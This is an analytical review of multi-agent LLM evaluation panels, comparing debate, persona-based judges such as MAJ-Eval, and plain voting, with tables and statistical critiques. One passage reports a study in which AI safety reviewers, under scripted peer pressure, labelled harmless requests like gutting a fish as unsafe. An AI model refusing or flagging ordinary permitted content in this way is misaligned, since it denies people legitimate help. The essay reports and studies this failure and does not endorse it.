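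The agents in *Beyond Consensus* were free to disagree, and the program averaged their scores as ChatEval does. This makes it less convincing to reply that ChatEval doesn't ask for a consensus, which Chan and colleagues present as a difference from earlier debate systems. The number of rounds is a better point, because ChatEval normally stops after two, while RMSE on the Korean essays generally kept rising after the first exchange.

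Defenders can also point to essay panels that improved on a single judge. In *LLM Agents at the Roundtable*, Jang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had a model create evaluators suited to the topic and the student's level, such as a middle-school teacher for an eighth-grade essay, partly to avoid criteria that are too strict or too lenient. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily. With GPT-4.1-mini, it rose from 0.364 for a single prompt to about 0.44 with the personas and 0.483 when discussion was added. But the personas also wrote twelve scoring criteria between them, and using twelve instead of four raised agreement by 22.9%, so much of the gain may come from more detailed criteria. Also, unlike in ChatEval, one model writes the entire discussion in a single response before a moderator sets the score.

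Even opposing roles can help if the agents who hold them don't set the scores. In *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an Advocate described only an essay's strengths and a Skeptic described only its weaknesses. A separate judge then scored one dimension at a time, using human-graded essays as examples. The table shows how often each method came within one point of a very high or very low human score.

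| Method | Essay set 7 (2,474 scores) | Essay set 8 (67 scores) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for all dimensions | 47.7% | 52.0% |
| One judge per dimension | 42.4% | 75.9% |
| The same, with debate | 57.5% | 63.8% |
| The same, with graded examples | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| The same, with both | 79.5% | 88.3% |

Debate beat the single judge on both sets. Compared with the fairer control of one judge per dimension, it did better on the large set and worse on the small one. The graded examples helped much more than debate, which fits the idea that many judges need to learn how high or low to score.

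The debate may still have pulled scores down. Keramati and colleagues examined 173 clear errors by the full system, and in 146 of them the score was too low. In 46 of those 146, placeholders for names and dates in the anonymized essays had misled the judge, but the score was also too low in 100 of the remaining 127 errors. The Skeptic always speaks last, which could contribute, though Keramati and colleagues did not report how often a judge without debate scores too low.

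A role that makes a weak model less accurate may have little effect on a stronger one. When Laddha and colleagues gave single judges a reference answer and asked for a one-word verdict, the strict and lenient personas each changed Qwen3 14B's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The lenient persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10.2 points. The strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's by 11.9 points when it reasoned before answering, but by only 1.4 when it answered immediately. The harmful role is therefore not always the strict one. Checking an answer against a reference leaves less room for leniency than grading an essay, so these results don't show that the roles in *Beyond Consensus* would have little effect on a strong model.

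## What discussion does to the judges' biases

If one agent rewards an answer for its length, another may object or repeat the mistake. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a debating panel is more or less biased than the single judge it starts from.

### Four changes that should not affect the verdict

The debate uses two of ChatEval's roles, General Public and Critic. General Public scores two answers and gives its reasons, then the Critic challenges that judgment and scores the answers itself. General Public may revise its scores, and its final scores after three rounds decide the verdict without a vote. The Critic's prompt pushes it to disagree, and Ma and colleagues strengthened the wording because smaller models tended not to criticize.

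To measure a bias, they ran each comparison twice, once normally and once with a change that every agent could see:

- *Position:* they swapped the two answers.
- *Length:* they padded the second answer.
- *Bandwagon:* they added a line such as "90% of people think Assistant 2 gave the better answer."
- *Visible reasoning:* they told the agents to work through the question step by step before comparing the answers.

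The consistency rate is the share of comparisons that get the same verdict both times. The test used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from CALM-Alignment, a set built from human preferences. The nine pairings of judge and Critic used four models: a 32B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The table averages the results over all pairings and both datasets.

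| Bias | Before debate | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 78.1% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| Length | 74.1% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Bandwagon | 73.2% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| Visible reasoning | 83.1% | 72.1% | 72.7% |

Consistency fell in the first round for every bias, in every pairing, on both datasets. Later rounds changed little. The only significant recovery was in bandwagon consistency, which rose by about half a point in round 3. The size of the drop depended heavily on which model was the Critic. With the Qwen judge on MT-Bench, position consistency fell from 77.2% to 75.4% when Llama was the Critic, but to 59.4% when DeepSeek-V3 was.

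### Bias or instability?

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. However, the consistency rate counts every changed verdict, not just those that favor the longer answer or a particular slot, so a debate that sometimes reverses verdicts at random would lower it too. Suppose discussion reverses a share f of verdicts, independently in the two runs. Ignoring ties, a consistency of c becomes

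c′ = c − (2c − 1) × 2f(1 − f).

For random reversals alone to explain the position drop from 0.781 to 0.687, their rate f would have to be about 9%. The drops for length and visible reasoning require 9% to 10%, and the bandwagon drop requires about 5%. Random reversals at a single rate could therefore explain three of the four results even if no bias grew. Such reversals are plausible when a Critic has to object to every judgment and the judge sometimes gives in.

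Ma and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by counting how many verdicts moved in each direction, or by repeating the debates after a harmless change of wording. The visible-reasoning test is also hard to interpret, because a judge that first solves the problem may have a good reason to change its verdict. The debates did make verdicts less stable, which is a serious fault in an evaluator whatever the cause.

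### A further judge, and a critic without position bias

In a second design, two to four models judge the answers separately, and a meta-judge model reads their judgments in shuffled order. It then either selects the best judgment or writes its own. Consistency was on average 1.4 percentage points lower than a single judge's, compared with 8.3 points lower after one round of debate. Position bias did not change significantly, and the bandwagon line reduced consistency the most, by 2.6 points. When the meta-judge wrote its own verdict from four judgments, position consistency was a barely significant 2.7 points higher than a single judge's. These panels mix several models, so the lack of discussion may not be the only reason they did better than the debating judges.

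Ma and colleagues also tried a Critic with no position bias, which they made by applying PINE to Qwen1.5 32B, an older model. PINE changes how a model processes the two answers so that their order cannot affect its output. The team measured position consistency after three rounds.

| Judge and dataset | No debate | Same model as Critic | PINE as Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, MT-Bench | 79.3% | 64.8% | 83.1% |
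| GPT-4o-mini, CALM-Alignment | 79.3% | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MT-Bench | 81.4% | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CALM-Alignment | 82.3% | 69.0% | 78.8% |

The PINE Critic avoids most of the harm of ordinary debate, but it improves on no debate by at most 3.8 points, and in one case does worse. It may also help just by agreeing with the judge more. In a published example, the judge gives both answers 9, and the PINE Critic gives the same scores and recommends keeping them. Running the Critic on ordinary Qwen1.5 would have tested this explanation. Adding PINE to the meta-judge's pool had little effect, partly because the meta-judge selected PINE's judgments less often than expected by chance.

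### How one agent's mistake becomes the panel's

One published debate has a different outcome when the two answers swap places. The question asks for a Python program that sorts ten words alphabetically "to form a sentence." One answer is a short program that prints the sorted words. The other adds needless code to capitalize the words and separates them with commas. GPT-4o-mini plays both roles, and before discussion it prefers the short program in both orders, by 8 to 4 and by 6 to 4.

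In the original order, the Critic objects that the short program's output is just a list of words, not a sentence, which anyone can confirm by reading it. The judge accepts the objection and lowers the program's score, which had been too generous. The short program still wins, 5 to 2.

In the swapped order, a weaker argument takes hold:

1. The Critic suggests that the complicated program deserves credit for trying to make the output more readable, and gives both programs 5.
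2. The judge adopts the argument and also gives both 5.
3. The Critic now says that the extra code did not improve the output, and gives both 3. The judge keeps the earlier argument anyway and puts the complicated program ahead, 5 to 4.
4. The Critic returns to its first argument and prefers the complicated program by 4 to 3. The judge's final score is again 5 to 4.

A vote at this point would count one argument twice. The agents also miss an obvious error in both debates. The short program's explanation refers to a `lower()` function that is not in the code.

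Judges who copy each other make a majority vote less accurate. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong in 10.4% of cases. If the second judge always repeats the first one's verdict, those two always form a majority and the error rate returns to 20%. If the second judge copies half the time, the error rate is 15.2%. For discussion to help, agents must be more likely to abandon wrong verdicts than right ones.

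A misleading cue can also reach every agent at once. In the published bandwagon debate, about the order of two events in Scottish history, the judge finds the second answer clearer and adds that this "is likely why it was favored by the majority." The Critic agrees, and the answer wins by 9 to 6. Neither agent notices that the answer dates the end of a siege to 18 May, although according to the passage it quotes, the siege ended before the English arrived on that day. There is no matching debate without the bandwagon cue, however, so the answer might have won anyway.

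In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) measured the effect of a shared cue directly. Six open models labeled content as safe or unsafe, first alone and then after reading messages from six invented peers. The peers either abstained or all asserted the wrong label, without giving reasons. The table shows how often the models labeled harmless content unsafe.

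| Condition | Average reviewer | Majority of the six reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Peers assert "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

All six models judged the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when judging alone, but called it unsafe after reading their peers' messages. Voting reduced false alarms when reviewers made different mistakes, but increased them once most reviewers made the same mistake.

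Reviewers who disagreed with their peers switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time but to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. This pull toward severity resembles that of the strict judge in *Beyond Consensus*. The peers were scripted and never argued, which is a harsher test than a real discussion, but even one wrong peer made reviewers abandon a correct "safe" label about 12 percentage points more often.

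### How often agents change their answers

Newer models can be much harder to persuade. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues. The groups used GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The questions asked for opinions rather than grades and had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether changes were for better or worse.

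In two-member debates, agents switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. Across all the groups, 92.2% to 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones. Agents told to be friendly strongly agreed with each other in 71% to 96% of replies, while those told to be hostile did so in 10% to 19%, but the difference hardly affected their answers. When Qian secretly ordered one agent to oppose the other, the other changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the order.

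Part of the reason may be that agents see their own earlier answers. Once Qwen3.8-27B had stated a choice, its probability of choosing the same option again rose from 45.9% to 93.0%. Agents that did switch mostly did so because they had accepted an objection. In one case, the other agent had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools.

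These results don't contradict the instability that Ma and colleagues found. Their judges gave numerical scores, so a single point could change the winner, and their Critics had to object.

A judge also needs to recognize which objections are sound. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) studied this in essay grading, with one GPT-4o-mini agent arguing for a score and another challenging its case. The study measured each agent's confidence by the probabilities of the words it generated, and had another model rate the agent's reasoning. The average correlation between confidence and rating was 0.335 for the first agent and 0.177 for the challenger.

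Confidence distinguished a seriously flawed argument from one without such a flaw 80.4% of the time for the first agent but only 63.4% for the challenger. Guessing would score 50%. These figures are optimistic because they come from the best of many confidence measures. Confident wording is therefore weak evidence that an objection is right. The study did not measure how often debate changed the essay scores or compare debate with a vote.

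### Discussion compared with a plain vote

Most comparisons at equal compute concern question answering. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents debated for three rounds, and the control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Across 23 models, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, but it had no advantage over the vote. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy was 84.6% after one round, 87.2% after two, and no higher after that.

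*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with letting agents revise their answers separately. On a difficult set of multiple-choice questions, separate revision was more accurate for all three models, by 2.7 to 6.0 points, and used less than half as many tokens. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better on average than voting on reasoning tasks, with many gains and losses canceling out.

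*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. Let p_t be an agent's belief in the correct answer after round t. In the paper's basic model,

E[p_{t+1} | p_t] = p_t.

Discussion may raise an agent's belief in the correct answer in one debate and lower it in another, but it does not improve that belief on average. Any gain in accuracy then has to come from combining the agents' answers. This can fail to hold if agents recognize good arguments, because their beliefs will then tend to move toward the truth. Agents seem less likely to recognize good arguments in grading, where arguments are harder to check.

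There is less evidence from grading, but it mostly agrees. Laddha and colleagues, whose debating panels all scored below their best member, also tried voting. Their best three-judge vote reached 89.61%, barely above the best single judge's 89.55%. Discussion did beat separate judgments in ChatEval, but it barely raised kappa.

Voting has weaknesses too. Judges often make the same mistakes, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Minority Sentinel* (Chuan He, 2026) found that when three models debating reasoning questions disagreed, the minority was right about a quarter of the time.

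Discussion can help in such cases if it brings out evidence that some judges missed. *MADIAVE* (2025), which also did not involve grading, found that debate worked better than a vote when each used ten model calls to infer product attributes from text and images. Debating agents could, for instance, compare the package dimensions with the picture, while a vote carried initial errors forward.

### A small gain in PersonaArena

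*PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a panel that agreed with people slightly better than its best member did. The panel grades how well a model plays an ordinary person in a simulated social scene, on eight dimensions such as emotional expression and adaptability. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2 score each scene separately, and the program averages their scores. If the models disagree too much on a dimension, each submits its reasons and evidence, and GPT-4o-mini sets the final score.

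The panel's overall correlation with human ratings was 0.683, compared with 0.669 for Qwen3-32B, 0.484 for Mistral and 0.330 for DeepSeek-R1. Shi and colleagues state that the panel agreed better with people on all eight dimensions, but in their table the panel's correlation is lower than its best member's on four. For interaction richness, for example, the correlation was 0.631 for the panel and 0.768 for Qwen3-32B. The simple average over the eight dimensions is 0.598 for the panel and 0.591 for Qwen3-32B.

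A gain of 0.014 is too small to show that the panel is better. Even if the panel's scores correlated at 0.95 with Qwen3-32B's, a difference this small would need about 1,000 human-rated scenes to be statistically significant. One run of the benchmark, with 18 models in 10 scenes each, produces only 180. Shi and colleagues report neither how many scenes people rated nor a margin of error.

The result is also weak evidence about discussion, because the judges never reply to one another and most of the benefit could come from averaging. Shi and colleagues did not test a plain average without the referee. The panel has a clearer advantage over a judge picked at random, since its three members have an average correlation of only 0.494. The panel is therefore useful to a designer who doesn't know which model judges best, but a designer with enough human ratings to find out could use Qwen3-32B alone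 and get almost the same agreement with a third of the calls or fewer.

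## MAJ-Eval: personas extracted from research papers

Designers hand-wrote most of the roles described so far, and some don't suit the task, like the news personas that ChatEval gives to agents judging advice about stress. In *Multi-Agent-as-Judge*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that persona descriptions are "often arbitrarily designed" and that the evaluators do not generalize, since each new task needs new roles and new dimensions. (This is Jiaju Chen's group, not the Chen and colleagues who tested competitive debate.) In their alternative, MAJ-Eval, a language model reads research papers about the people who would use a text and builds personas from the opinions it finds there.

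Yu repeated both complaints a month later. In the version they published at the ACL conference, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the complaints and the claim of closer agreement with experts.

### From papers to personas

A designer starts by writing a short task description and choosing the research papers. In the first of two tests, MAJ-Eval evaluated questions and answers for parents to use while reading a storybook to a child aged 3 to 6. According to the task description, parents want questions that are grounded in the story but also introduce common knowledge from outside it. In the second test, MAJ-Eval evaluated short summaries of medical research.

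Chen and colleagues looked for studies based on interviews. They followed citations from the papers that introduced each dataset and searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "qualitative interview" to find recent work. They then picked three papers for the storybook task and two for the medical one.

A model reads each paper paragraph by paragraph, skipping the related work, and lists the people mentioned in the paper who have a stake in the task. For each kind of stakeholder, the model writes a one-sentence description and a list of opinions, with supporting evidence from the paper. MAJ-Eval merges similar stakeholders from different papers into groups, such as parents or clinicians.

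A second prompt turns every opinion into a separate persona, so a list of six opinions from parents should produce six simulated parents. Each persona has a name and five parts:

- demographic information, such as age and career
- an "evaluative dimension", which is the opinion reworded to fit the character
- a specialty
- psychological traits
- social relationships with other stakeholders

Only the second part comes directly from the opinion in the paper. The model makes up most of the rest, and it reuses some names. For example, one Sarah Thompson is a teacher and another is an emergency ward doctor.

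### How the groups score a text

Each agent first scores the text alone and gives its reasons. The agents in a group then discuss their evaluations, and a coordinator decides who speaks next. The chosen agent reads everything written so far and may criticize it, revise its own score, or answer "NO MORE COMMENTS" and give a final score. The discussion ends when every agent has given a final score or the group reaches a turn limit.

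Agents debate only within their own group, so teachers don't debate with parents. The program then averages the final scores within each group, and an aggregator model writes a summary of where the agents agreed and disagreed. MAJ-Eval's overall score is the average of the group averages, so a group of three agents counts as much as a group of six.

To discourage conformity, the prompts instruct agents to judge from their own perspective and not to give evaluations that "closely mirror those of other agents." This may prevent the copying that Ma and colleagues observed, but an agent that genuinely agrees with the others has to say something different.

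### Emma Watson and the mower

One of the simulated teachers is Emma Watson, a 27-year-old who specializes in interactive learning. She is energetic and intuitive, and often shares teaching insights with her colleagues. As an evaluator, she prefers simple "what" questions that get children thinking.

This preference is hard to trace because Chen and colleagues print the extracted evidence for parents and clinicians but not for teachers. One of the three source papers is *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025). It describes a trial of StoryMate, a reading app with a GPT-4 chatbot. The participants were 12 children, 14 parents and 13 education experts, mostly from Shanghai. Nine of the experts were primary-school teachers.

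None of the teachers quoted in the StoryMate study asked for "what" questions. The closest remark is an education expert's recommendation to start with simple questions and gradually make them harder. Some parents said that questions like "What do you think of XX?" were a little difficult for their children. Emma's preference may come from one of the other two papers, or the model may have added it.

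In the published example, the teachers judge a question about a story in which a rich man "got together as many mowers as ever he could" to cut his hay, while his poor neighbor "could not hire a single man." The question is "what do you use to cut hay?" and the answer is "a mower."

Emma gave the pair 5 out of 5, arguing that short, direct "what" questions work best at this age. Two other teachers, Michael Chen and Sarah Thompson, each gave it 4. They wanted a capital letter, a more conversational tone and a follow-up question to encourage deeper thinking. The group's average was 4.33, close to the human average of 4.56, while G-Eval and ChatEval both gave the pair 3.

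Here the persona clearly affected the score, since Emma rewarded the exact form of question her description favors. But all three teachers missed that the question treats a mower as a tool, when the mowers in the story are hired men. In their summary, the teachers praise the pair for connecting to the story's "content about mowers" and for teaching children about farming tools. The human raters liked the pair too, so missing the mistake brought the panel closer to their ratings.

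### Results on two datasets

The storybook test used 70 question-answer pairs from StorySparkQA, and the medical test used 102 summaries from MSLR-Cochrane. Chen and colleagues ran MAJ-Eval on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B, and compared it with G-Eval, ChatEval and two older metrics, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which measure how similar a text is to a reference. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings, taken from the 2025 paper. The last column gives the highest correlation for any other method on any model.

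| Human rating | MAJ-Eval, Claude | MAJ-Eval, Qwen | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Storybook questions: overall** | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 (ChatEval) |
| Grammar | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.32 (ROUGE-L) |
| Relevance of the answer | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 (G-Eval) |
| Consistency with the context | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.34 (ChatEval) |
| Educational appropriateness | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 (G-Eval) |
| **Medical summaries: overall** | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.34 (G-Eval, ChatEval) |
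| Fluency | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.25 (ChatEval) |
| Population, intervention and outcome | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.31 (G-Eval) |
| Direction of the effect | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 (G-Eval) |
| Strength of the evidence | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.28 (ChatEval) |

MAJ-Eval has the highest overall correlation on both datasets. G-Eval's best overall correlation on the storybook questions was 0.31. The Claude version of MAJ-Eval beats every other method on only three of the eight separate dimensions, but this is a demanding comparison because the best competing method varies by dimension. Against G-Eval and ChatEval running on the same Claude model, it leads on six of the eight. It loses clearly on grammar and by 0.01 on the population, intervention and outcome dimension.

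Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result on grammar to the agents' priorities, since simulated teachers and parents care more about educational value than about correct sentences. A simpler explanation is that the rows of the table seem to compare the same overall score with different human ratings. In the printed examples, each MAJ-Eval agent gives one score per text, and the answer form for G-Eval has space only for overall quality. One score cannot match human ratings of both grammar and educational value when a text is strong in one and weak in the other.

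The results for medical summaries fit this explanation. The Qwen version extracted from its papers the claim that clinicians check a study's population, intervention, comparator and outcome (the PICO framework). The simulated clinicians' correlation on the dimension that covers three of these four elements was 0.16, lower than the clinical librarians' 0.19, even though one would expect the clinicians to do well on it.

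Averaging across groups helped Qwen more than Claude. Qwen's best single group scored 0.34 on the medical summaries, and the average of all four groups scored 0.39. With Claude, the teachers alone matched the full panel's 0.47 on storybook questions, and the emergency physicians alone scored 0.40 on medical summaries, compared with the panel's 0.39. The average is still a reasonable choice because a designer could not have known in advance which group would do best.

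### How much 70 questions can show

The storybook result is uncertain because the sample is small. The usual way to put a confidence interval around a correlation is to convert it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)] = ½ ln(1.47 / 0.53) ≈ 0.510.

For a Spearman correlation with n texts, the standard error of z is about

√[1.06 / (n − 3)] = √(1.06 / 67) ≈ 0.126.

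The 95% interval for z is 0.510 ± 1.96 × 0.126, or 0.263 to 0.757, which converts back to a correlation between 0.26 and 0.64. This range includes ChatEval's 0.36 and G-Eval's 0.31. For the medical result of 0.39 on 102 summaries, the same calculation gives 0.21 to 0.55.

Overlap with the interval does not settle whether MAJ-Eval outperforms ChatEval. Both methods scored the same texts, so the test depends on how closely their scores agree, which Chen and colleagues don't report. If the two sets of scores correlated at 0.5, a standard test for correlations measured on the same texts would give p ≈ 0.31 for the gap between 0.47 and 0.36, and at 0.8 it would give p ≈ 0.11. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size would require about 500 pairs if the scores correlated at 0.5 and about 200 if they correlated at 0.8. The medical lead of 0.05 is even less certain.

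MAJ-Eval's lead over ChatEval on the same Claude model is much larger, 0.47 to 0.20, and would probably pass such a test. But the way Chen and colleagues ran ChatEval may have put it at a disadvantage.

### An empty second answer

Here ChatEval had to score one text at a time, but Chen and colleagues adapted its template for comparing two answers, which has slots for "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2". The second slot is empty in both printed examples. ChatEval's agents respond that Assistant 2 provided nothing to evaluate, but they still give it a score. In the medical summary example, both agents give the empty slot a 0, although the scale starts at 1.

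Comparing each text with an empty competitor could lower ChatEval's correlation in two ways. The agents use part of their short evaluations to discuss the blank text, and good and mediocre texts may look equally acceptable beside it, so ChatEval can't rank them if many receive the same score. Chen and colleagues did not test ChatEval with a template for single texts, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also kept ChatEval's original General Public and Critic personas, and the two agents wrote the same evaluation word for word in the mower example.

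The medical example has a different problem, which is that it gives a misleading impression of G-Eval's score. People gave the summary, about oxygen therapy for chronic lung disease, 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues convert scores out of 5 to this scale by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so the 3 from MAJ-Eval's medical researchers becomes 0.50 and ChatEval's 4 becomes 0.75. G-Eval's 3.08 would become 0.52, almost exactly the human score, but the paper reports it as 1.00. The correlations would not change if all of G-Eval's scores were converted the same way.

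MAJ-Eval's written feedback on this summary is much more detailed than ChatEval's. Its medical researcher personas point out that the summary doesn't distinguish between patients whose blood oxygen drops and those whose doesn't, which the reference summary does. But they also call the summary "broadly accurate", even though it reports "some evidence" that the therapy may improve exercise performance, where the reference states that the evidence allows no firm conclusions about effectiveness.

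### What the long personas add

To test the personas, Chen and colleagues replaced each one with a single line, such as "You are a preschool teacher who often reads books to your students," but still had the agents discuss the texts. The table shows the overall Spearman correlations.

| Roles | Storybooks, Qwen | Storybooks, Claude | Medical, Qwen | Medical, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
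| Full persona | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

(The last figure is 0.39 in the paper's main results.)

On the storybook questions, the full personas add very little. The Claude panel beat the best ChatEval result by 0.11 with full personas, and still led by 0.07 with one-line roles, scoring 0.43. Even on educational appropriateness, where experience with children should matter most, the one-line roles reached 0.37 and the full personas 0.40.

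The full personas matter more for medical summaries. Without them, both panels fall below G-Eval's 0.34. This may be because a model can tell what a preschool teacher looks for in a question without a research paper, but a one-line medical role leaves out useful instructions, such as checking whether a summary specifies which patients it applies to. The gains are uncertain because there are only 102 summaries, but the full personas matched or beat the one-line roles on every dimension, with both models and on both datasets.

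This ablation removes several things at once, as ChatEval's did. Replacing Emma's profile with one line deletes her criterion as well as her age, temperament and colleagues. A third condition, with the criteria but no characters, would have separated the effect of the criteria from that of the characters. Jang and colleagues' essay panel improved considerably with additional scoring criteria, so the criteria are a likely source of the gain here too.

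The comparison also doesn't test whether the research papers are necessary, although drawing personas from them is MAJ-Eval's main innovation. It compares long personas based on papers with short personas. A designer could instead ask the model to invent five detailed clinicians without reading any papers. If the invented clinicians scored just as well, the benefit would come from the detail in the prompts, not the papers.

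### Before and after discussion

Chen and colleagues saved the agents' scores from before the discussion, which allows a fair comparison between debating and averaging separate judgments. After discussion, correlation with human ratings rose in 15 of the 20 groups, and the average correlation rose for both tasks with both models. If discussion had no effect and the groups were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But the groups are far from independent, since they judged the same texts with the same two models.

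This is still some of the better evidence for using discussion in grading, and it conflicts with Laddha and colleagues' finding that debate made panels less accurate than their best member. The difference may be that MAJ-Eval's agents had different criteria to discuss. They did not have to reach a consensus. After discussion, Claude's agents agreed more closely with one another, while most of Qwen's groups agreed less.

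The language-researcher agents on the storybook panel were among the groups that got worse. According to Chen and colleagues, these agents first followed the task description closely, but then began to consider vocabulary richness and whether a question helps children draw inferences. Human raters had not scored these qualities. Chen and colleagues argue that such debates can add further dimensions to human evaluation.

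That may be true, but it can't also count as evidence that the panel judges well. If a higher correlation shows that discussion works and a lower one shows that the agents have found something people overlooked, no result could count against the method. Researchers could test the claim by having teachers rate the same questions for vocabulary and inference, then comparing those ratings with the agents' scores.

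### What a score costs

Building the personas takes about 34,000 tokens per paper, and each group uses about 18,000 tokens to discuss one text. Chen and colleagues estimate a total of 141,329 tokens, or $0.42, to build personas from two papers and have four groups discuss one text. The personas only need to be built once, so each additional text would cost about $0.22 at their price of $3 per million tokens.

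The Claude panels had five groups for storybooks and six for medicine. On the same assumptions, judging all 70 question-answer pairs costs about $19 and all 102 summaries about $34. The true cost is higher because $3 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's input price, and Anthropic charged five times as much for output. Evaluating a text takes 34 seconds on Claude and 26 on Qwen, though the groups could run in parallel. The panels are much cheaper than hiring clinicians, but a fairer comparison is a single judge with a good list of criteria, which needs one call per text.

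### Has MAJ-Eval removed the arbitrariness?

In MAJ-Eval, the designer no longer writes the personas but still chooses the papers they are extracted from. Chen and colleagues chose papers for recency, relevance and "resource considerations", and a different selection would have produced different personas.

Members of the MAJ-Eval team also wrote or co-wrote all three storybook papers and the paper that introduced StorySparkQA. Their ideas about good questions could therefore have shaped both the personas and the human ratings that the personas had to match. This would raise the correlation without showing that the method works as well with other people's papers.

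Which model reads the papers matters as well. Given the same papers, Claude and Qwen found different stakeholders.

| Task | Claude's groups | Qwen's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Storybook questions | AI developers, children, educational experts, parents, teachers | AI developers, children, early childhood educators, language researchers, parents |
| Medical summaries | Clinicians, emergency physicians, interdisciplinary clinicians, medical researchers, systematic review experts, public health consumers | Clinical librarians, clinicians, evidence synthesis researchers, medical researchers |

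Only two of the medical groups appear on both lists. Members of the public are on just one version of the panel, although no one decided whether to include them. Both panels still reached the same overall correlation of 0.39 on the medical summaries. This might reassure designers, but it could also mean that the choice of stakeholders has little effect on the scores.

The children's group is another sign that the agents may be relying mostly on what the model already knows about good questions, whichever character they play. One member of the group is Emily Thompson, a four-year-old from Seattle who asks countless questions. In the StoryMate study, many real children struggled to put their feelings into numbers on a seven-point questionnaire, so the researchers switched to simpler questions. Yet with Claude, the scores from MAJ-Eval's simulated children correlated with human ratings at 0.41,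 the same as the simulated parents' scores.

The extraction is only partly faithful to the papers. Chen and colleagues print Qwen's list for parents in full, and one opinion in it, that adult-sounding questions and difficult vocabulary confuse children, is easy to trace. Participants in the StoryMate study did say this about the app. But Qwen uses this evidence to support a wider claim, that parents also care about correct grammar. In another entry, parents want questions to go beyond the story, but the evidence given is the task description, so Qwen attributed to parents a criterion that the designer wrote.

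Real disagreement among parents also disappeared. In the StoryMate study, one father thought young children's reading should stick to the story, without additional knowledge, while many other parents wanted more outside knowledge. None of the six opinions on Qwen's list represents the father's view. The model may have overlooked parents like him because the task description stated that parents want outside knowledge. A panel meant to represent different stakeholders should include such a parent, especially since his objection applies directly to the texts it judges.

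Some personas have opinions they can't use to judge a text. Thomas Kessler, a retired reviewer in Munich, worries that reviews written with language models devalue rigorous methods. He could hold this against every machine-written summary, good or bad. His opinion probably comes from the choice of papers, since one of the two medical sources is about the uses and harms of language models in systematic reviews. Interview studies of AI tools record what people think of the tools, and those opinions don't always provide a standard for judging the tools' output.

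Small changes in the setup could alter the results too. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of personas in multiple-choice question answering, found that prompt format caused more instability than settings such as temperature. The best and worst personas for a task could change between similar experimental settings. If grading behaves the same way, MAJ-Eval's teacher personas might not perform as well with a rewritten prompt. Chen and colleagues also ran Claude at a temperature of 1.0 and Qwen at 0.6, so the same model could extract different personas from the same papers on a second attempt.

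MAJ-Eval does better on the second complaint, that evaluators do not carry over to other tasks. Its prompts for extracting stakeholders, building personas and running the discussion are templates, so moving from storybooks to medicine required only a new task description, new papers and a new answer format. Hand-written panels such as ChatEval's have no comparable procedure for changing their roles. However, MAJ-Eval needs a task that researchers have already studied through interviews, and it was tested on only two tasks.

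Extracting personas from papers also leaves a record that hand-written personas lack. Each opinion should come with evidence from a named paper, so a designer can correct it before the panel scores anything, and a critic can check it, as with the parents' supposed concern for grammar. For the record to be useful, designers would have to publish all the personas and evidence. But the 2025 paper prints only one sample persona per group, for one version of each panel, and the evidence for two groups.

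## Personas generated for each text or built from trait profiles

MAJ-Eval builds its personas once and uses them for every text in a task. Designers who don't want to write personas by hand can also have a model generate new ones for each text, or have a program choose judges from a large pool defined by expertise and personality.

### MPAQ: four new personas for each argument

MPAQ, which Jin, Bao and colleagues (2025) present in *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment*, grades short arguments on controversial topics. In the datasets it uses, 10 or more people per argument said whether they would recommend it, and their answers were combined into a quality score from 0 to 1. Grading has four steps:

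1. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reads the topic and the argument and names four personas, with a phrase describing what each should examine. It learned to do this from examples written by GPT-4o-mini.
2. A second fine-tuned version of the model plays each persona separately. It gives the argument a whole number from 0 to 9 and then lists strengths and weaknesses.
3. A small added network turns the model's internal representation of that number into a decimal between 0 and 1.
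4. The program averages the four decimals.

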